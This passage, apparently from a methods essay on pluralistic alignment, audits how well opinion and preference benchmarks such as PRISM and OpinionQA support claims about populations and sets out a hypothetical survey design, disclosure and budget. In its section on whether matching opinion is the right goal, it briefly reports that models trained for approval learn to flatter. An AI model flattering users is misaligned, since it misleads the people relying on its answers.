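The third is a set of four steps that Eckman and colleagues recommend alongside PAIR, their method of copying ratings from under-represented groups. They advise developers to use social science research to identify traits that affect both who rates and how they rate; collect those traits from raters and find matching population figures; calculate weights; and use the weights in training. An evaluator would use the weights in scoring instead. The three levels and the items marked "new" are suggestions, not established rules.

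| What to report | Claims | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of pluralism and exact claim | All | Wu and Bodhwani |
| Who paid for the work and who did it | All | AAPOR |
| Population, source of the sample and recruitment | Group, population | Wu and Bodhwani; AAPOR |
| Exact questions, languages and dates | Group, population | AAPOR |
| Who wrote the candidate responses, and how | All | Wu and Bodhwani |
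| Model version, settings and number of responses drawn | All | Wu and Bodhwani in part |
| Metric, and each group's size, score and uncertainty | All | Wu and Bodhwani |
| Weighting traits, the reason for each, and the source of the totals | Population | Eckman and colleagues; AAPOR in part |
| Number of people removed from each group, and why | Group, population | New |
| How often people gave the same answer twice | Group, population | New |
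| Outside figures not used in the weights | Population | New |
| Highest level of claim, in one sentence | All | New |

Publishing every rater's traits could identify people in small groups, a risk that Eckman and colleagues also raise. Builders can publish group totals and share individual records with researchers under an agreement.

### PRISM

PRISM records what 1,500 people thought of chatbots' answers in late 2023. Kirk and colleagues recruited them through Prolific and first asked about their backgrounds and how they thought a chatbot should behave. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider. The researchers instructed the models to answer in 50 words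 or fewer, partly so that length would not influence the ratings.

The participants were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English, and more than 40% of them came from the United States or Britain. In those two countries, Kirk and colleagues recruited samples of at least 300 people matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, though the samples were still somewhat skewed. The balanced subset has 473 people, or about 240 per country if they split evenly, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points for each. Elsewhere, the researchers set quotas so that the countries most active on Prolific would not dominate.

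Model rankings varied between regions. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among people in Africa than overall, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this variation is probably chance, and some may reflect the topics people chose to ask about.

PRISM supports claims about groups of English-speaking Prolific users. Extending these claims to a wider population would be hard because the survey recorded participants' religion and education but not their politics, so nobody can correct for the sample's political make-up.

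### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys conducted between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns to family life. Pew recruited the respondents from randomly chosen addresses, and the researchers used each respondent's answers, traits and survey weight to calculate results for US adults overall and for 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 and over.

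"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" compared nine models with US survey respondents, scoring each model by how many steps on the answer scale separated its answers from theirs. All 60 demographic groups were closer to the general population than any model was. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%. Telling models to answer as a particular group usually brought their answers slightly closer to that group's, but it didn't remove any of the gaps in how well they matched different groups. The models are long out of date, but the human answers are still a good record of US opinion when the surveys were run.

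Anyone repeating a result for a small group needs to check the group's size first. The smallest survey had 2,524 respondents, so a group that makes up 2% of adults would have about 50 members, and its result on any one question would have a margin of error of 14 points.

OpinionQA supports population claims about survey answers, but Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether their multiple-choice results carry over to ordinary conversation.

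GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues released in 2023, covers many countries, using questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. It contains only national percentages, not individual answers, so users cannot calculate results for a religious minority or try different weights. Wu and Bodhwani advise users to check the original surveys' sampling, question wording, weighting and dates. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Durmus's team found that models' answers had a Western bias and that asking a model to speak for a particular population could produce harmful stereotypes.

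### The audit

| Benchmark | Population | Recruitment | Group sizes | Weights or matching | Highest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | English-speaking Prolific users | Volunteers, with quotas | 1,500 people; 473 in the balanced US and UK subset | Age, ethnicity and gender in two countries | Group |
| OpinionQA | US adults, 2017–2021 | Random addresses | 2,524–10,221 per survey; some of the 60 groups are small | Survey weights | Population, for survey answers |
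| GlobalOpinionQA | Residents of many countries | National surveys | In the original surveys | In the original surveys | Population, for survey answers, where the original survey is good enough |
| Community Alignment, survey | Adults in five countries | YouGov's volunteer panels | 3,000 per country | Age, gender, education and region | Group |
| Community Alignment, dataset | Hired raters in the same countries | Data-labelling company | 3,603 people; 2,215 in the balanced subset | Age, gender and ethnicity in the subset | Group |
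| OvertonBench | US Prolific users | Volunteers, with quotas | 1,208 people; about 60 per question | Age, gender, ethnicity and party | Group, but not for single viewpoints |
| *PLURAL* | Simulated preferences for 20 countries | Models wrote them from survey answers | 100 survey respondents per country; 31–40 human judges per comparison | Sex, age and education | Method |

None of the six benchmarks supports the claim that a population prefers one chatbot's responses to another's. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA have the best samples, but their respondents never saw a chatbot's responses. PRISM, Community Alignment and OvertonBench had people judge responses, but those people were volunteers or hired raters.

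The Community Alignment survey comes closest to supporting a population claim, with 3,000 people in each country judging real responses. To make a provisional claim, the researchers would need to weight the answers by respondents' religion and politics as well, and compare the weighted sample with official figures. This would not require new interviews if YouGov already has that information about its panel members.

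### From a claim to a report

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A developer wants to announce that its chatbot "represents the nation" on family and religion. The country has 20 million adults, of whom 50% belong to the majority faith, 40% have no religion and 10% belong to a minority faith.

A testable version of the claim is that adults, both overall and within each religious group, feel represented by the chatbot's answers more than half of the time. This is a population claim about Overton pluralism. The estimand is the percentage of answers to 40 questions that adults would rate 4 or 5 out of 5 for representing their own view.

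The builder hires a survey company that recruits its panel from random addresses and has already asked members their religion. A proportional sample of 1,000 would include only 100 members of the minority faith, so the builder selects 250 of them. Each person rates six answers. A pilot study suggests that two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, which would make six ratings as informative as three independent ones. Within each group, the builder also weights by age, sex, education, region and religious attendance, which reduces the effective sample size by a sixth.

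| | Share of adults | People | Group weight | Effective ratings | Margin of error | Feel represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority faith | 50% | 400 | 1.25 | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 62% |
| No religion | 40% | 350 | 1.14 | 875 | 3.3 points | 71% |
| Minority faith | 10% | 250 | 0.40 | 625 | 3.9 points | 44% |
| All adults | 100% | 1,000 | | 2,230 | 2.1 points | 64% |

The claim holds for the country as a whole but not for the minority faith. With only 100 people from that group, the margin of error would have been 6.2 points, and the builder could not have ruled out a true figure just above 50%. Without the group weights, the national figure would have been 61%, because the minority made up a quarter of the sample.

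| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 interviews at $25 | $25,000 |
| Pilot study with 100 people at $25 | $2,500 |
| Paper booklets and help for people offline | $2,500 |
| Repeat questions for 150 people a week later, at $10 | $1,500 |
| Writing, translating and reviewing the questions | $6,000 |
| Analysis and report | $7,500 |
| Total | $45,000 |

The published disclosure fits on one page.

| Item | Disclosure |
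|---|---|
| Claim | Population claim, Overton pluralism. Adults feel represented by 64% of answers (interval 62–66%). The claim fails for the minority faith, at 44% (40–48%). |
| Who did the work | The developer paid. An outside survey company collected the answers from 2 to 20 March. |
| Population | Adults in private households who read either national language. About 3% of adults read neither. |
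| Sample | Panel recruited from random addresses, with extra members of the minority faith. Of 1,250 people invited, 1,000 took part. The response rate is 4% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel. |
| Questions | 40, drawn at random from users' conversations about family and religion. Full wording attached. |
| Model | Version and date attached. Default settings, five answers per question, one shown to each person at random. |
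| Weights | Census totals for age, sex, education and region; national values survey for religion and attendance. Effective sample: 743 people. |
| Precision | Margins allow for weighting and for repeated ratings by one person, but not for bias from nonresponse. |
| Outside checks | Registered voters: 84% in the weighted sample, 82% in official figures. "Religion should guide family life": 47% agree, compared with 49% in the national values survey. |
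| Data quality | 18 people said that an answer to a different question represented their view. Removing them changes no result by more than 1 point. On repeated questions, 84% of answers fell on the same side of the cut-off. |
| Limits | No group results for single questions, because the minority's margin would be about 18 points. |

The developer can say that adults usually feel represented by the chatbot's answers on these questions, but has to add that members of the minority faith usually do not. A sensible next step is to interview some of them about what the answers left out.

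### The cost

A small research team may not have $45,000, and real interviews could cost more than $25 each. If the price per interview doubled, the total would be about $74,000. But most of the expense comes from getting reliable results for a minority. A national result with a margin of 3.6 points would take only 300 interviews.

Researchers already spend similar sums on less representative samples. PRISM's 1,500 participants earned about £15,750, before any platform fees, at £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes. For Community Alignment, pay alone came to about $109,000 if each comparison took one minute and every rater earned the lowest hourly rate. Companies that buy preference data in contracts of $500,000 or more can afford a survey like the one above. Teams that can't afford one can make a group claim or a method claim instead. They can change "Americans prefer" to "our American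 participants on Prolific preferred" at no cost.

### Demographic groups as stand-ins for values

Because demographics are weak predictors of individual judgments, a test could report good scores for every demographic group and still miss a deep disagreement. Suppose 80% of people who say religion is important to them prefer response A, compared with 20% of those who don't. If half of younger people and half of older people prefer A, results by age would show no gap.

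PRISM provides some evidence for this objection. After controlling for the type of conversation, 11% of the tested links between people's identities and their topics were statistically significant, at a level where chance would produce about 1%. Identity therefore affected what people discussed, but people from very different backgrounds often asked much the same things. Even when they asked the same question, such as whether God exists, they preferred different answers.

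OvertonBench's opinion groups get closer to people's values, but no census counts how many people hold each view, so a benchmark builder can't weight a sample by them. The groups also change from one question to the next.

Demographic traits are still useful for drawing and weighting a sample. Wu and Bodhwani see them as a way to define and audit a population, not as a sign of what its members think. Builders can also report results for groups defined by their answers to a few questions about values, asked before participants see any model responses. If those questions come from a national values survey, the builder also knows how common each answer is nationally.

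### Whether matching opinion is the right goal

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that AI developers should not try to match people's preferences, however well a survey measures them. Where most people see small bribes as normal, a model that matched local opinion would help its users pay them. People also tend to reward answers that agree with them, so models trained for approval learn to flatter. Kazeev and Phan want every model to meet a fixed minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Models that meet it could adapt to local language and customs and take different sides where legitimate values conflict.

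PRISM's participants seem to share some of these priorities. On average, they rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100. Their ratings of how important it is for a model to share their values averaged only 54 and varied widely.

The argument is convincing for questions of fact. If 30% of a country's adults wrongly believed that a vaccine was dangerous, a model that matched public opinion exactly would tell three in ten users that the vaccine was dangerous. An accurate model would never say this, but it could tell a user who asked that 30% of adults believe it.

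The argument is weaker for questions that facts alone cannot settle, such as whether adult children should take in an ageing parent. Kazeev and Phan allow pluralism on legitimate value conflicts, so developers still have to find out what people think about those conflicts. The floor is also open to dispute. For example, some governments require models to endorse particular claims, and Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that a developer there may not be able to both obey the law and be honest.

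A developer could also abuse a floor by declaring an awkward disagreement settled and no longer asking about it. To guard against this, developers can decide before the survey which questions they will answer by a fixed standard, publish the list, and survey people on those questions anyway. If 40% of a religious minority reject an answer the developer considers accurate, the developer can keep the answer and still publish that figure. Santurkar and colleagues similarly recommend separating measuring opinions from matching them. They offer OpinionQA as a way to find out whom a model misrepresents, and warn developers not to treat its scores as a target.
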